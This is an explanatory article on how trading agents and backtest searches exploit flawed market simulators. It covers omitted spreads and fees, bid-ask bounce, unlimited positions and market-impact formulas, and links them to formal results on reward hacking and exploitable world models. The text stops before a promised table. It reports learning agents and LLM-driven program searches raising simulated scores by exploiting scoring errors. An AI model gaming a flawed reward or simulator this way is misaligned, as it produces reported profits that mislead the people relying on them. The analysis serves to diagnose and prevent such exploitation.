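# How trading agents exploit unrealistic simulators: omitted costs, limited liquidity and market impact

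## What a simulated market leaves out

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to buy and sell financial assets such as shares, futures and cryptocurrencies. The program, or agent, follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing what orders to send based on what the agent observes (prices, news, its own holdings). Mistakes with real money are expensive, so developers usually train and test agents in a simulator, a program that imitates the market. The most common test is the backtest, which runs a strategy on past prices and records the profit it would have made under stated assumptions.

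Past prices come from other people's trades, so a simulator's developer has to supply a rule for what happens to the agent's orders. The simplest rule is that every order goes through at once, in full, at the recorded price. Real trades meet frictions, meaning anything that makes a trade costlier, slower or smaller than an ideal one. If the simulator omits a friction, a policy that profits from the omission can score as well as one with real foresight. Simulator exploitation is learned behaviour whose simulated reward depends on such an error or omission. It can produce an unexecutable policy, one whose simulated trades nobody could make in the real market at the assumed prices, sizes or times.

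### How an exchange fills an order

An exchange keeps an order book for each asset, listing the open offers to buy and sell. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the book. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. The small example book below comes from *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019).

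| Shares wanted | Bid (buyers' price) | Ask (sellers' price) | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

The best bid is $585.33 and the best ask is $585.94. The 61-cent gap between them is the spread, and the point halfway, $585.635, is the mid-price. A trader who immediately buys a few shares pays 30.5 cents per share more than the mid-price. This half-spread is about 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the mid-price.

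The exchange matches an incoming order with the best-priced waiting order first. If several orders wait at the same price, most exchanges fill the oldest first. Some instead divide the trade in proportion to order size, which gives traders a reason to post larger orders than they want (*Limit Order Books*, 2010). Each trade takes place at the waiting order's price, so an order too large to fill at the best price gets progressively worse prices for the remainder (*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, 2010).

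Suppose an agent sends a market order to buy 800 shares. The exchange fills 200 at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and the last 200 at $586.89. The agent pays $468,982, or about $586.23 a share. A backtest that fills orders at the mid-price would record $468,508, $474 too little. The half-spread accounts for $244 of the difference, and the other $230 comes from buying 600 of the shares above the lowest ask. The best ask is now $586.89, with 100 shares left, and the mid-price has risen by 47.5 cents before any other trader has reacted.

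A larger order, for 1,000 shares, would exhaust the visible sell orders after 950. If the agent tried to sell its 800 shares straight back, there would be bids for only 491.

The agent could instead post a limit order at $585.33 and wait. If the order fills, the agent saves the spread, but *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) points out that it fills only if a suitable market order arrives, which may never happen. The wait depends on the order's place in the queue and on the flow of incoming orders, and traders cancel many limit orders before they fill, according to *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025). A simulator that fills a limit order whenever the recorded price touches its limit ignores the queue.

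### The frictions, and when each one matters

Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, divide trading costs into explicit ones, which appear on a bill, and implicit ones, which appear only in the price. Commission is an explicit cost, the fee that a broker or exchange charges for a trade, and is usually a fixed fraction of the sum traded. It reduces returns most when turnover is high, that is, when the agent trades a large part of its portfolio in a given period. Théate and Ernst charge 0.1% of the sum traded to represent all trading costs. At that rate, an agent that sells its whole portfolio and buys a new one every trading day pays 0.2% of its capital a day, which adds up to about 50% over a year of 252 trading days. An agent that does the same once a month pays 2.4% a year.

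The spread matters most for thinly traded assets and for strategies with a small expected profit per trade. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (Sun, Wang and An, 2021) describes scalping, in which traders hold an asset for seconds or minutes to catch small price movements. In the order book above, a scalper who buys and sells with market orders needs the quotes to rise by 61 cents, about 10 basis points, to break even before commission.

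Slippage is the difference between the price a strategy assumed and the price it got. For the 800-share order, it was about 59 cents a share, measured against the mid-price. Théate and Ernst use "slippage costs" for the sum of spread, market impact and delay, while other writers mean only what remains after the spread. To interpret a claim that a backtest "includes slippage", one therefore needs to know which price the comparison starts from.

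Latency is the delay between a decision and the moment the order reaches the exchange, during which the market keeps moving. A one-second delay hardly affects an agent that rebalances monthly but would ruin one that holds positions for less than a second. Backtests on daily prices often assume no delay by computing a signal from the closing price and filling the order at that same price. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that a trader could not normally obtain that fill.

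Liquidity is the ease with which a trader can buy or sell without moving the price, and real markets have a limited amount of it. When an order is larger than the supply at acceptable prices, the exchange makes a partial fill, and the rest of the order waits or lapses. Traders usually measure an order against available liquidity by its participation rate, which is its size as a share of market volume over the same period. Limited liquidity barely affects a small account trading a large company's shares. It becomes the main constraint as the account grows or the agent moves into small companies and obscure contracts, and it is severe when the agent has to exit a position quickly.

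Market impact is the price change that a trader's own trades cause. The temporary part affects the current trade, while the permanent part stays in the price and affects later trades. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) distinguishes the direct effect of a large market order, which uses up the best price levels, from the indirect effect of a limit order, which other traders see in the book and react to. Impact matters for orders that are large relative to market volume and for agents that repeatedly trade the same asset in one direction.

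Borrowing and funding costs build up the longer a position is held, however rarely the agent trades. To profit from a falling price, a trader borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, and the lender charges a fee for the loan. A trader who buys with borrowed money pays interest, and holders of some cryptocurrency futures make regular funding payments to the other side. An agent that trades so rarely that every other omitted cost seems minor can still lose its profit to borrowing costs.

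### How training and selection reach the gaps

Many trading agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward; over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of rewards. Nobody shows the agent correct trades. Théate and Ernst use the daily return on the portfolio as the reward, and the simulator computes that return from a bookkeeping rule. With *Q* for the number of shares bought, *p* for the price and *C* for the cost rate, the rule for cash is:

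new cash = old cash − *Q* × *p* − *C* × |*Q*| × *p*

Only the last term represents trading costs. Without it, switching between holdings is free, and nothing in training discourages an agent from switching every day. The term makes cost strictly proportional to the sum traded, so an order for a million shares costs the same per share as an order for ten.

Developers can exploit a simulator's flaws without training a model, simply by selecting the best backtest results. If a developer backtests a hundred prompts for a language model and keeps the most profitable, a backtest that omits the spread is likely to favor a prompt that trades often for small gains. Xu and colleagues show how quickly the options multiply. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, so a developer who runs each five times and keeps the best run has chosen from 60 results. For FinMem, a published language-model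 trading agent with layered memory, the developers chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period.

Newer systems automate the search, and none of the three described here needs to change the language model's weights. In *MadEvolve* (2026), a language model rewrote parts of a trading program over 200 rounds, and any version that raised the backtest score became the new best. The score was profit minus an estimate of market impact, and it rose from roughly $82,000 to $194,000 in the first 28 rounds. Throughout, the model left the price forecasts unchanged and altered only how the program sized and executed its orders, where the result depends most directly on how the simulator treats frictions. The gain may well be genuine to the extent that the impact estimate is right, but if the estimate is too low for some kind of order, the same search would find that too. In *Trading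 Strategy Optimization via Textual Gradient* (2026), a program grew from nine lines of logic to 78 over eight generations, while its score on the data used for the search rose from 0.24 to 9.84. *AlgoEvolve* (2026) adds an outer loop that rewrites the instructions for the search itself.

### Kinds of simulator

The crudest simulator is the closing-price backtest, which holds one price per asset per day or minute, and sometimes the volume traded. These data contain no order book, so the developer has to assume the spread and depth. Many studies assume complete fills at the close without discussing the choice, as Xue (2026) observes in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*. Xue's test system, by contrast, can delay orders by whole periods, cap each order at a share of the period's volume, cancel the excess, and add charges for half-spread and impact.

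Market replay plays back recorded orders or prices, which do not react to the agent. With a full record of the order book, a simulator can take spread and depth from the data. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, built such a simulator for bitcoin. Their agent has ten five-minute steps to sell 20 units, and for most of that time each sale moves down through ten recorded price levels, much like the 800-share order above in reverse. The median visible depth was 20.9 units, so the whole order would have used up nearly all of it. Yet the next step uses the recorded book unchanged, however much the agent has just sold. The paper calls the replay "frictionless" for this reason, although it does charge for spread and depth. Each book is also an average over five minutes, which hides moments when liquidity was thin.

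*Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) replays a year of futures trading without market impact and acknowledges that its measured cost therefore has no component that grows with order size or participation rate. Ignoring impact is a fair approximation for small, infrequent orders, but *LOB-Bench* (2025) notes that it becomes inaccurate for large or frequent ones. Balch and colleagues warn that a learning agent may come to exploit price histories that would not exist if the market responded to its orders. Some developers add an estimated response to the replay, but its accuracy depends on the formula used. *RL-Exec* (2025), for instance, charges fees, fills orders level by level and shifts the price after each trade, then lets the shift fade.

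In a reactive simulator, later orders and prices depend on what the agent has done. The older kind is agent-based, which means that a population of simple artificial traders sends orders to a simulated exchange and the agent under test trades among them. Some of these models have no order book, and *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) describes a class that replaces it with a simple approximation of price impact. Balch and colleagues used ABIDES, an open-source platform with a full matching engine that can also simulate network delays. Its artificial traders respond to the current price, so an order can have lasting effects. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure the artificial traders behave like real ones.

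Other models draw each new order from probabilities that depend on the state of the book, without simulating individual traders. They react to a large order, but sometimes only briefly. In one widely used model of this type, the price moves while the order is in progress, but afterwards the book evolves as if nothing had happened (*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, 2026). Generative simulators, the newest kind, are neural networks trained on recorded order messages to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts words. Frey (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, inserted large orders into five such models and found that prices responded but did not drift back afterwards.

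| Simulator | Spread and depth | Delay and partial fills | Effect on later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing-price backtest | Only as an assumed charge | Delay in whole periods; cap on share of volume | None, unless a formula adds it |
| Market replay | From the recorded book | Possible; place in the queue is an estimate | Little or none, unless a formula adds it |
| Agent-based | From the artificial traders' orders | Possible | Yes, as realistic as the artificial traders |
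| Generative | From orders the model produces | Possible | Yes, learned from data; recovery may be missing |

Commission, borrowing and funding costs are bookkeeping entries that can be added for any row of the table, so a simulator lacks them only if its developer left them out.

Using real-time prices does not correct these omissions. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models live share prices and live odds from the prediction market Polymarket for 50 days, but the trades existed only in a simulated account. It assumes that the agents have a negligible effect on prices, and Xu and colleagues note that it excludes fees and spreads. *AgenticAITA* (2026) lists as a limitation that its dry run sent no orders and so did not model slippage, spread or exchange fees.

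*Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (Hanetho, 2023), a master's thesis that trained agents to trade natural gas futures, states these assumptions openly. Its "No slippage" assumption is that there is "sufficient liquidity in the market to fill any orders placed by the ...", whatever their size, at the quoted price. Its "No market impact" assumption is that the agent's money is "not significant enough to move the market". It also assumes that short-selling carries no extra cost. The agents did pay a transaction cost, and in backtests from 2017 to 2022 their average Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) was 83% higher than that of buying and holding. Hanetho notes that the impact assumption depends on the depth of the market. It is probably close to true for a small account in the nearest-dated gas contract, which is usually the most liquid. The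 backtest cannot show at what order size the assumption fails, because it fills every order without moving the price.

Many studies do not fully describe how they simulated trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026) counted 80 studies that ran language-model or similar agents in a closed trading loop; 47 reported transaction costs, and 47 reported how orders turned into trades. Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, which required papers to state a commission and at least one other friction for every applicable experiment. None of the 14 papers they could assess on costs met it. Both counts cover only what was reported, so some of these studies may have included costs they did not describe.

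### Two other causes of false profit

A backtest can also mislead because the policy used information from the future, or because it overfitted to chance patterns in past prices that will not recur. Xu and colleagues treat these as separate threats that need separate evidence.

Suppose a policy correctly predicts that, after certain patterns of orders, the quotes in the example book will rise by 20 cents on average. A simulator that fills trades at the mid-price credits the policy with 20 cents a share on every round trip, a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holdings. In the real market, a buyer who pays the ask and sells at the bid loses 61 cents to the spread, for a net loss of 41 cents a share. The policy used no future information, and it did not overfit, since the pattern also appears in new data.

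The usual remedies for the other two problems would therefore miss it. To keep out future information, researchers control what the agent could have known, including what a language model remembers from training. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) removes dates, disguises the names of shares and rescales prices. It deals with costs separately, by filling orders at the next day's opening price and charging 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price gap. The standard check for overfitting is to run the policy on data that played no part in its design. Profit from a chance pattern tends to vanish on the new data, but the 20 cents from the missing spread appear again because the simulator still fills orders by the same rule.

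## Why an optimiser finds the missing cost

Suppose a simulator leaves out a cost that is the same for every share. For any policy, then,

simulated value = real value + omitted cost per unit traded × amount traded

where value means expected total profit. Both accounts make the same trades, but only the real one pays the cost. The identity is exact as long as the agent's orders leave later prices alone. If they do not, or if the cost differs from trade to trade, the omitted cost per unit is an average over the policy's own trades.

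An optimiser here is any procedure that searches for the highest simulated value, whether a training algorithm or a developer comparing backtests. Suppose a simulator omits a trading cost of 2 cents a share. Policy A trades 100 shares a day and really earns $5, while policy B trades 1,000 shares a day and really loses $3. In the simulator, A earns $7 and B earns $17, so an optimiser picks B.

The argument extends to any number of policies. Call the policy with the highest simulated value the winner. In the simulator it scores at least as well as the policy that is best in reality, so whatever it lacks in real value it must make up in the last term of the identity. Hence

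real value of best policy − real value of winner ≤ omitted cost per unit × extra amount the winner trades

The left side cannot be negative, so the winner trades at least as much as the best policy. The inequality also limits the harm from omitting the cost, so the omission hardly matters if all the candidate policies trade about the same amount. For example, an agent whose only task is to sell 20 bitcoin by a deadline pays about the same commission however it spaces the sales, so a simulator without commission will still rank the schedules correctly.

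As with the 20-cent forecast above, more data does not remove the error. As the backtest gets longer, the average simulated daily profit approaches the real daily profit plus the omitted cost of a day's trading.

### A scalper that cannot lose

The stock market model in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread* (Roll, 1984) shows how an agent could find such an error. A dealer buys at the bid and sells at the ask, and customers arrive at random to buy or sell. The last traded price therefore jumps between the bid and the ask even when the asset's value doesn't change, an effect called the bid-ask bounce.

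Suppose the mid-price stays at $100, with a bid of $99.99 and an ask of $100.01. At each step, the last traded price is equally likely to be the bid or the ask, regardless of earlier prices. The simulator fills every order at the last traded price. A simple scalping policy holds one share after a trade at the bid and is short one share after a trade at the ask.

In the simulator, a share bought at $99.99 is worth either $99.99 or $100.01 one step later. The gain is either 0 or 2 cents, which averages 1 cent, and a short position gains the same on average. Over 390 one-minute steps, a full trading day on the US stock market, the policy makes $3.90.

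In reality the mid-price never moves, so holding the share earns nothing, and each share traded costs the half-spread of 1 cent. The policy switches sides on about half of the steps, and each switch requires trading two shares, one to close the old position and one to open the new one. The policy therefore trades an average of one share per step and loses $3.90 over the day, if the last position is valued at the mid-price.

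| Fill rule | Price paid when buying | Price received when selling | Average result over 390 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last traded price | $99.99 | $100.01 | +$3.90 |
| Last traded price, plus a half-spread charge | $100.00 | $100.00 | $0.00 |
| Real quotes | $100.01 | $99.99 | −$3.90 |

The half-spread charge in the middle row corrects only half of the error for the scalper. The charge is right for a policy that ignores the last traded price, because such a policy buys after high prices as often as after low ones and its fills average out at the mid-price. The scalper buys only after low prices, so it starts each trade a cent on the favourable side of the mid-price, and the charge just cancels that cent. The omitted cost is 1 cent a share for one policy and 2 cents for the other in the same simulator, which means an optimiser can raise its score by changing when it trades as well as how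 often. Filling purchases at the recorded ask and sales at the recorded bid removes the error for both policies.

A simulated score of zero is not safe either. With the half-spread charge in place, any forecast that adds a tenth of a cent per share makes the scalper profitable in the simulator, but it still loses nine tenths of a cent per share in the real market.

Real mid-prices move, which makes the bounce harder to see but doesn't remove it. Roll shows that news adds to the variance of price changes but leaves the covariance between successive changes at minus the square of the half-spread. If the mid-price in the example moved randomly by about 5 cents a step, the scalper would still average 1 cent a step in the simulator. After a single day, that average would typically be almost four standard errors above zero, and more data would make it look even more convincing.

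In a real market, the dealer earns the profit that the simulator gives the scalper. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) notes that in Roll's model a contrarian strategy, which buys after falls and sells after rises, earns the spread when it fills other people's market orders. An agent could try to earn the spread with limit orders, but they would have to queue and would often go unfilled. The simulator lets the agent trade immediately and still collect the spread.

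### Bounce in recorded prices

The same effect has inflated results on real share prices. Several researchers had reported large short-run profits from contrarian strategies, which buy recent losers and sell recent winners. *Profitability of Short-Term Contrarian Strategies* (Conrad, Gultekin and Kaul, 1997) traced these profits largely to the bounce. When the researchers used bid prices, which cannot jump to the ask, the profit from reversals disappeared entirely for NASDAQ shares and mostly for shares on the New York and American exchanges, where trivial trading costs eliminated the rest.

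A 2004 conference paper by Avramov and co-authors also found contrarian profits smaller than the likely trading costs. The largest reversals came in shares with high turnover and low liquidity, which are expensive to trade. An optimiser that ranks shares by profit before costs will therefore tend to choose those with the highest omitted cost per unit.

The scalping example fits some markets better than others. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) found no bounce in its one-second data. Successive changes in the last traded price had a correlation of 0.093, the same as for successive changes in the mid-price, so the scalper would probably lose money there even in simulation. For SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, *The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026) concludes that bounce accounts for at most a small fraction of the correlation between successive returns. Dealers who adjust their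 quotes to shed unwanted holdings can also cause reversals.

Some reversals are real but too small to trade on. *Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets* (2026) still found them in prices averaged from bid and ask quotes, which rules out bid-ask bounce. The gain was about 1 basis point before costs, while the broker that supplied the quotes had a median bitcoin spread of 5.4 basis points. Spreads on the exchange Binance are far narrower, so fees are the main obstacle there. A simulator that omits those fees would show a false profit from a correct forecast, even with perfect price data.

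### Positions without limit

The scalper held one share, but the simulator would fill an order for a million at the same price, and the simulated profit would grow in proportion. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and colleagues, 2021) proves in Lemma 2.1 that, in a market without trading costs or position limits, no finite position is best if some strategy never loses and sometimes gains. This holds even for a risk-averse trader. The scalper's strategy meets the condition in the simulator with the fixed mid-price, since each step pays 0 or 2 cents.

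No finite position is the best one, because adding one more unit of the free strategy gives a result that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Any trader who prefers more money to less will therefore prefer the larger position. In the published proof, the value of the strategy also grows without bound as the position grows, but that does not hold for every kind of risk aversion. Under exponential utility, one of the paper's own examples, the value of a bet that pays 0 or 2 cents approaches a ceiling as the stake rises. The lemma still holds because no finite stake reaches that ceiling.

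Once the mid-price moves, the scalper sometimes loses and the lemma no longer applies. A risk-averse trader would then stop at some finite size. But standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward and ignores risk, and doubling a position that is profitable on average doubles the expected reward. The agent's position therefore tends towards whatever cap the developer set, and the cap determines the reported profit. If the cost per share rises with order size, as it does in models of market impact, the best position can be finite even without a cap.

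Buehler and colleagues also work out when no strategy has a positive expected profit in a market with trading costs. Under their Proposition 3.3, the expected future value of each asset must lie between the bid and the ask for a small trade. The three fill rules in the table illustrate this condition. After a low price, the expected next price is $100.00. Under the first rule, the simulated bid and ask are both $99.99, so buying has a positive expected profit. With the half-spread charge, they are $99.98 and $100.00, so the expected price equals the ask. The real quotes are $99.99 and $100.01, so the expected price lies between them and no trade has a positive expected profit. Buehler and colleagues use this condition to remove expected profits from simulated markets.

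### Luck and omission

An optimiser overestimates how well its chosen policy will perform, even when the simulator's errors are random and average zero. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias. They study robot simulators, where masses and friction coefficients are uncertain; in a market simulator, the uncertain quantity might be the spread. The developer draws *n* sets of plausible values for the uncertain quantities, builds a simulator from each, and scores every policy by its average over the *n* simulators. In expectation, this average is correct for a policy fixed in advance but too high for the policy chosen because it scored best.

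To see why, note that the top score in any set of draws is at least as high as the score of any particular policy in those draws, including the one that is truly best. Taking expectations over the draws gives

expected value of the top score ≥ highest true expected value

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The average of several maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, and the two are equal only if one policy is best, or tied for best, in essentially every set of draws.

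Suppose the half-spread is either 1 or 3 cents with equal chance. One policy never trades. Another trades 100 shares with a forecast worth 2 cents a share, so it makes $1 when the half-spread is 1 cent and loses $1 when it is 3 cents. Both policies make zero on average. With one simulated market, the better policy scores $1 half of the time and zero otherwise, so the expected top score is 50 cents. When each policy's score is averaged over two simulated markets, the expected top score is 25 cents, and with 100 markets it is about 4 cents.

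Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected top score never rises as *n*, the number of simulators, grows. A policy's average score over *n* + 1 simulators equals the mean of the *n* + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one simulator at a time. Choosing the best policy separately for each smaller set gives a mean at least as high as choosing one policy for all of them.

The derivation depends on each fixed policy's score being right on average, and an omitted cost violates that assumption. If all 100 simulators charge no spread, the trading policy scores $2 in each of them and $2 on average, although it is worth nothing. For the winning policy, the identity from the start of this section therefore gains a term:

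simulated value = real value + omitted cost per unit traded × amount traded + luck

More data or more varied simulators shrink the last term and leave the middle one as it was.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, ran simulations that separate a lucky pick from a pattern built into the prices. In one, a program tried 100 random signals on returns that were pure noise and kept the one with the strongest result. That signal looked statistically significant on the data used to choose it in 99.3% of 1,000 runs, but on fresh data in only 5.5%, about what chance alone produces. In another, a contrarian rule traded on prices with a built-in bid-ask bounce. It looked significant in 100% of runs on both the first set of data and the fresh data.

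The settings of that experiment imply a strong bounce, with a correlation of −0.4 between successive daily returns. Roll notes that real correlations are much smaller because news dominates price changes, so a bounce of realistic size would need more data to reach significance. But the evidence for it strengthens steadily as the data grow, while the best result produced by chance improves only slowly as more signals are tested. In Nikolopoulos's noise experiments, going from 100 to 1,000 candidate signals raised the best signal's average test statistic only from 2.79 to 3.48.

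### When a wrong simulator reverses a ranking

A simple cost error reversed the ranking of policies A and B. The general question is when a simulator error, known or not, will reverse the ranking of two policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies errors in the reward. It calls two reward functions hackable if some policy beats another under the first but loses to it under the second.

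In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the stated reward covers the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one. If it covers only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the second result. Roughly, omissions are safe when everything left out matters no more in total than any single item left in. Trading costs easily fail this test because a frequent trader pays hundreds of small ones.

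Skalse and colleagues also describe a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). Maximising a reward that covers only some of the features that matter can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include diminishing returns. An uncapped scalper reaches the same outcome more directly, because every extra share it holds adds $3.90 a day to both the simulated profit and the real loss.

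A missing commission is usually an error in the reward. Missing partial fills or market impact are errors in the transitions, the rules that determine what state follows an action, because they leave the agent with the wrong holdings or facing the wrong prices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, extends the definition to this case. For a given reward and set of policies, two transition models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

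value of π > value of π′ under one model, and value of π′ > value of π under the other

Its main theorem assumes that the two models do not rank all policies identically and that neither gives every policy the same value. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to its own. Under these conditions a reversed pair always exists, even if one considers only policies whose value is close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

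The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two models always agree on which small changes are improvements, and the paper shows that they must then rank all policies the same way.

The theorem assumes that the rankings differ and rules out the harmless case in which the simulator only scores some unequal policies as equal. For an omitted charge per share, the identity gives much the same conclusion without the theorem, because of two policies with nearly equal real value, the simulator will give the higher score to the one that trades more. The theorem is more useful for errors that nobody can write down, such as those of a neural network trained to imitate a market. It does not show that the reversal is large or that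 training will find it. Among policies within 1 cent of the best real value, for instance, no reversal can cost more than 1 cent.

### Small errors and long horizons

A simulator that predicts prices accurately can still produce large reversals in the ranking of strategies. The scalper's simulator reproduces the sequence of traded prices perfectly, so a test of its price forecasts would find no error. Its only error is in the fills, which are off by 2 cents on a $100 share, yet it ranks scalping above doing nothing when in reality doing nothing is better.

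*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a starker example, in which a small error compounds. An agent starts in a state that pays 1 at every step. One action keeps it there, while the other carries a 1% risk of moving it permanently to a state that pays nothing (for a trader, this could be the broker closing the account). The simulator swaps the effects of the two actions, so no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point. If each future reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, the simulator values the safe policy at about 50 and the risky one at 100. The true values are the reverse.

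The paper turns this trade-off into a "safe horizon". Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance (the most by which the two models can disagree about the chance of any event). Scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let ε be the largest reversal one is willing to tolerate. No pair of policies has a reversal larger than ε in both models as long as the effective horizon is at most

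*H* = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 this reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 390 steps, one per minute of the trading day, requires an error below about one in 150,000, which few market simulators are likely to achieve.

The formula describes the worst case, however. Many errors are much less harmful, and the kind of error can matter more than its size. The paper compares several pairs of small models with an effective horizon of 10 steps. In one pair, the probabilities differed by up to 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66. In another, they differed by at most 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. A third pair differed by up to 0.14 and had no reversal, because the second model blurred all the probabilities of the first in the same way.

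### Do the assumptions fit trading?

The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions. This assumption is defensible for markets if prices and order sizes have upper limits, because exchanges quote prices in fixed steps and usually accept orders in fixed units. The number of states is still extremely large. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state. A trader cannot see hidden orders or other traders' plans, and the paper leaves such cases to future work. A real market also doesn't have one fixed set of transition rules, since other traders adapt.

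The requirement of an open set of policies is harder to meet. A policy stored as a table, with separate action probabilities for every state, meets it, but a neural network normally does not, because it has far fewer adjustable weights than an order book has states, and changing its behaviour in one state also changes it in others. The main theorem then does not apply directly, but the first step of its proof still does. If some small change in the weights raises simulated profit and lowers real profit, the networks before and after the change form a reversed pair. When the simulator omits the spread, such a change exists whenever the network can trade slightly more often on signals too weak to cover it.

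*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that Skalse and colleagues' standard is too strict, since almost any imperfect reward fails it. It proposes that a definition of reward hacking should include a threshold, so that only policies whose true reward falls below it count as reward hacking. In trading, a natural threshold is the result of not trading. The scalper and policy B both fall below it, but a policy that really earns $5 when $6 was possible does not, even if the simulator's estimate of its profit is slightly wrong.

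The case is different for developers who choose from a short list of prompts or strategies, because a finite list contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list, some imperfect reward differs from the true one without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs, and shows that the same conditions do not guarantee an equivalent result for transition models. Its counterexample is a set of three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no simulator of that task could reverse them. Which finite lists are safe in general remains an open question.

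When the suspected error is an omitted charge per share, a developer can check a finite list of policies using only the identity. One policy stays ahead of another as long as its simulated lead exceeds the omitted cost per share times the number of extra shares it trades. For example, a policy that leads by $10 a day and trades 400 more shares a day than its rival stays ahead if the omitted cost is below 2.5 cents a share.

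## How market impact is modelled, and which models pay a trader for trading

Large orders cost more per share than small ones and affect later prices, but the checks so far left out both effects. A developer who wants to simulate large orders therefore needs a formula for market impact. The formula determines how large a position looks worthwhile, and a badly chosen one also lets the agent profit from buying and selling without any forecast.

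### The formulas

The simplest cost model is a flat fee, as in Théate and Ernst's rule for cash:

cost per share = *c* × *p*

where *p* is the price and *c* is a fixed rate, such as 5 basis points. Later prices don't change.

The Almgren–Chriss model, named after Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss, splits impact into a permanent and a temporary part. Klöck, Schied and Sun (2012), in *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool*, write the price a trader gets as

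*P* = *P*⁰ + γ × (*X* − *X*₀) + *h*(*v*)

Here *P*⁰ is the price that would have held without the trader, *X* is the number of shares the trader now holds and *X*₀ is the number at the start. γ is the permanent price change per share bought. The trading rate *v* is the number of shares bought per unit of time (negative for sales), and *h* is the temporary impact. In the linear version, *h*(*v*) = η*v*, impact adds γ*Q*²/2 + η*Q*²/*T* to the cost of buying *Q* shares steadily over a time *T*. Trading more slowly reduces only the second term.

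The square-root law is an empirical rule for a metaorder, a large order that a trader splits into many smaller child orders. Hey, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact*, give the price change at the end of a metaorder as

*I* = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

where *Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* is the volume the whole market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change) and *Y* is a constant of about 1. Buying 1% of the daily volume of a share with 2% volatility therefore moves its price by about 0.2%, or 20 basis points. The function is concave, which means that each additional share moves the price less than the one before.

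Real impact also fades after a trade. Propagator models describe this with a sum over the trader's past trades:

price now = starting price + sum of *G*(time since trade) × *h*(size of trade) + noise

The function *h* gives a trade's initial effect on the price, and the propagator *G* gives the fraction of that effect that remains as time passes. All impact is permanent if *G* never falls, and temporary if *G* drops to zero straight after the trade.

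In the model of Anna Obizhaeva and Jiang Wang, *h* is linear and *G* decays exponentially, as e^(−ρ*t*), where *t* is the time since the trade and ρ the rate of recovery. The model's order book has the same number of shares at every price and refills at rate ρ. *Price manipulation in models of the order book* (Gatheral, 2009) shows that the cheapest way to buy in this model is to trade one block at the start, an equal block at the end, and the rest at a steady rate in between. If ρ times the trading period is 2, each block is a quarter of the order. Under linear Almgren–Chriss costs, the cheapest schedule has no blocks, so an agent trained only to minimise expected cost would learn a different schedule from each formula. Other propagator models use a power law for *G*, *t*^(−β) with β between 0 and 1, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly than any exponential.

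### How the formula sets the size of a trade

Suppose a forecast is worth 10 basis points on every dollar traded, before costs. The share has 2% daily volatility, *Y* is 1, and the simulator charges the full square-root impact on every share in the order. If the order is a fraction *x* of daily volume, the cost is 200√*x* basis points, and

profit ∝ *x* × (10 − 200√*x*)

The trade breaks even when √*x* = 0.05, which is 0.25% of daily volume. Setting the derivative to zero gives 10 = 300√*x*, so profit peaks at *x* = 1/900, or about 0.11% of daily volume. At that size, impact cancels two thirds of the edge. The table shows the results for a share with a daily volume of $1 billion, alongside those for a flat fee of 5 basis points.

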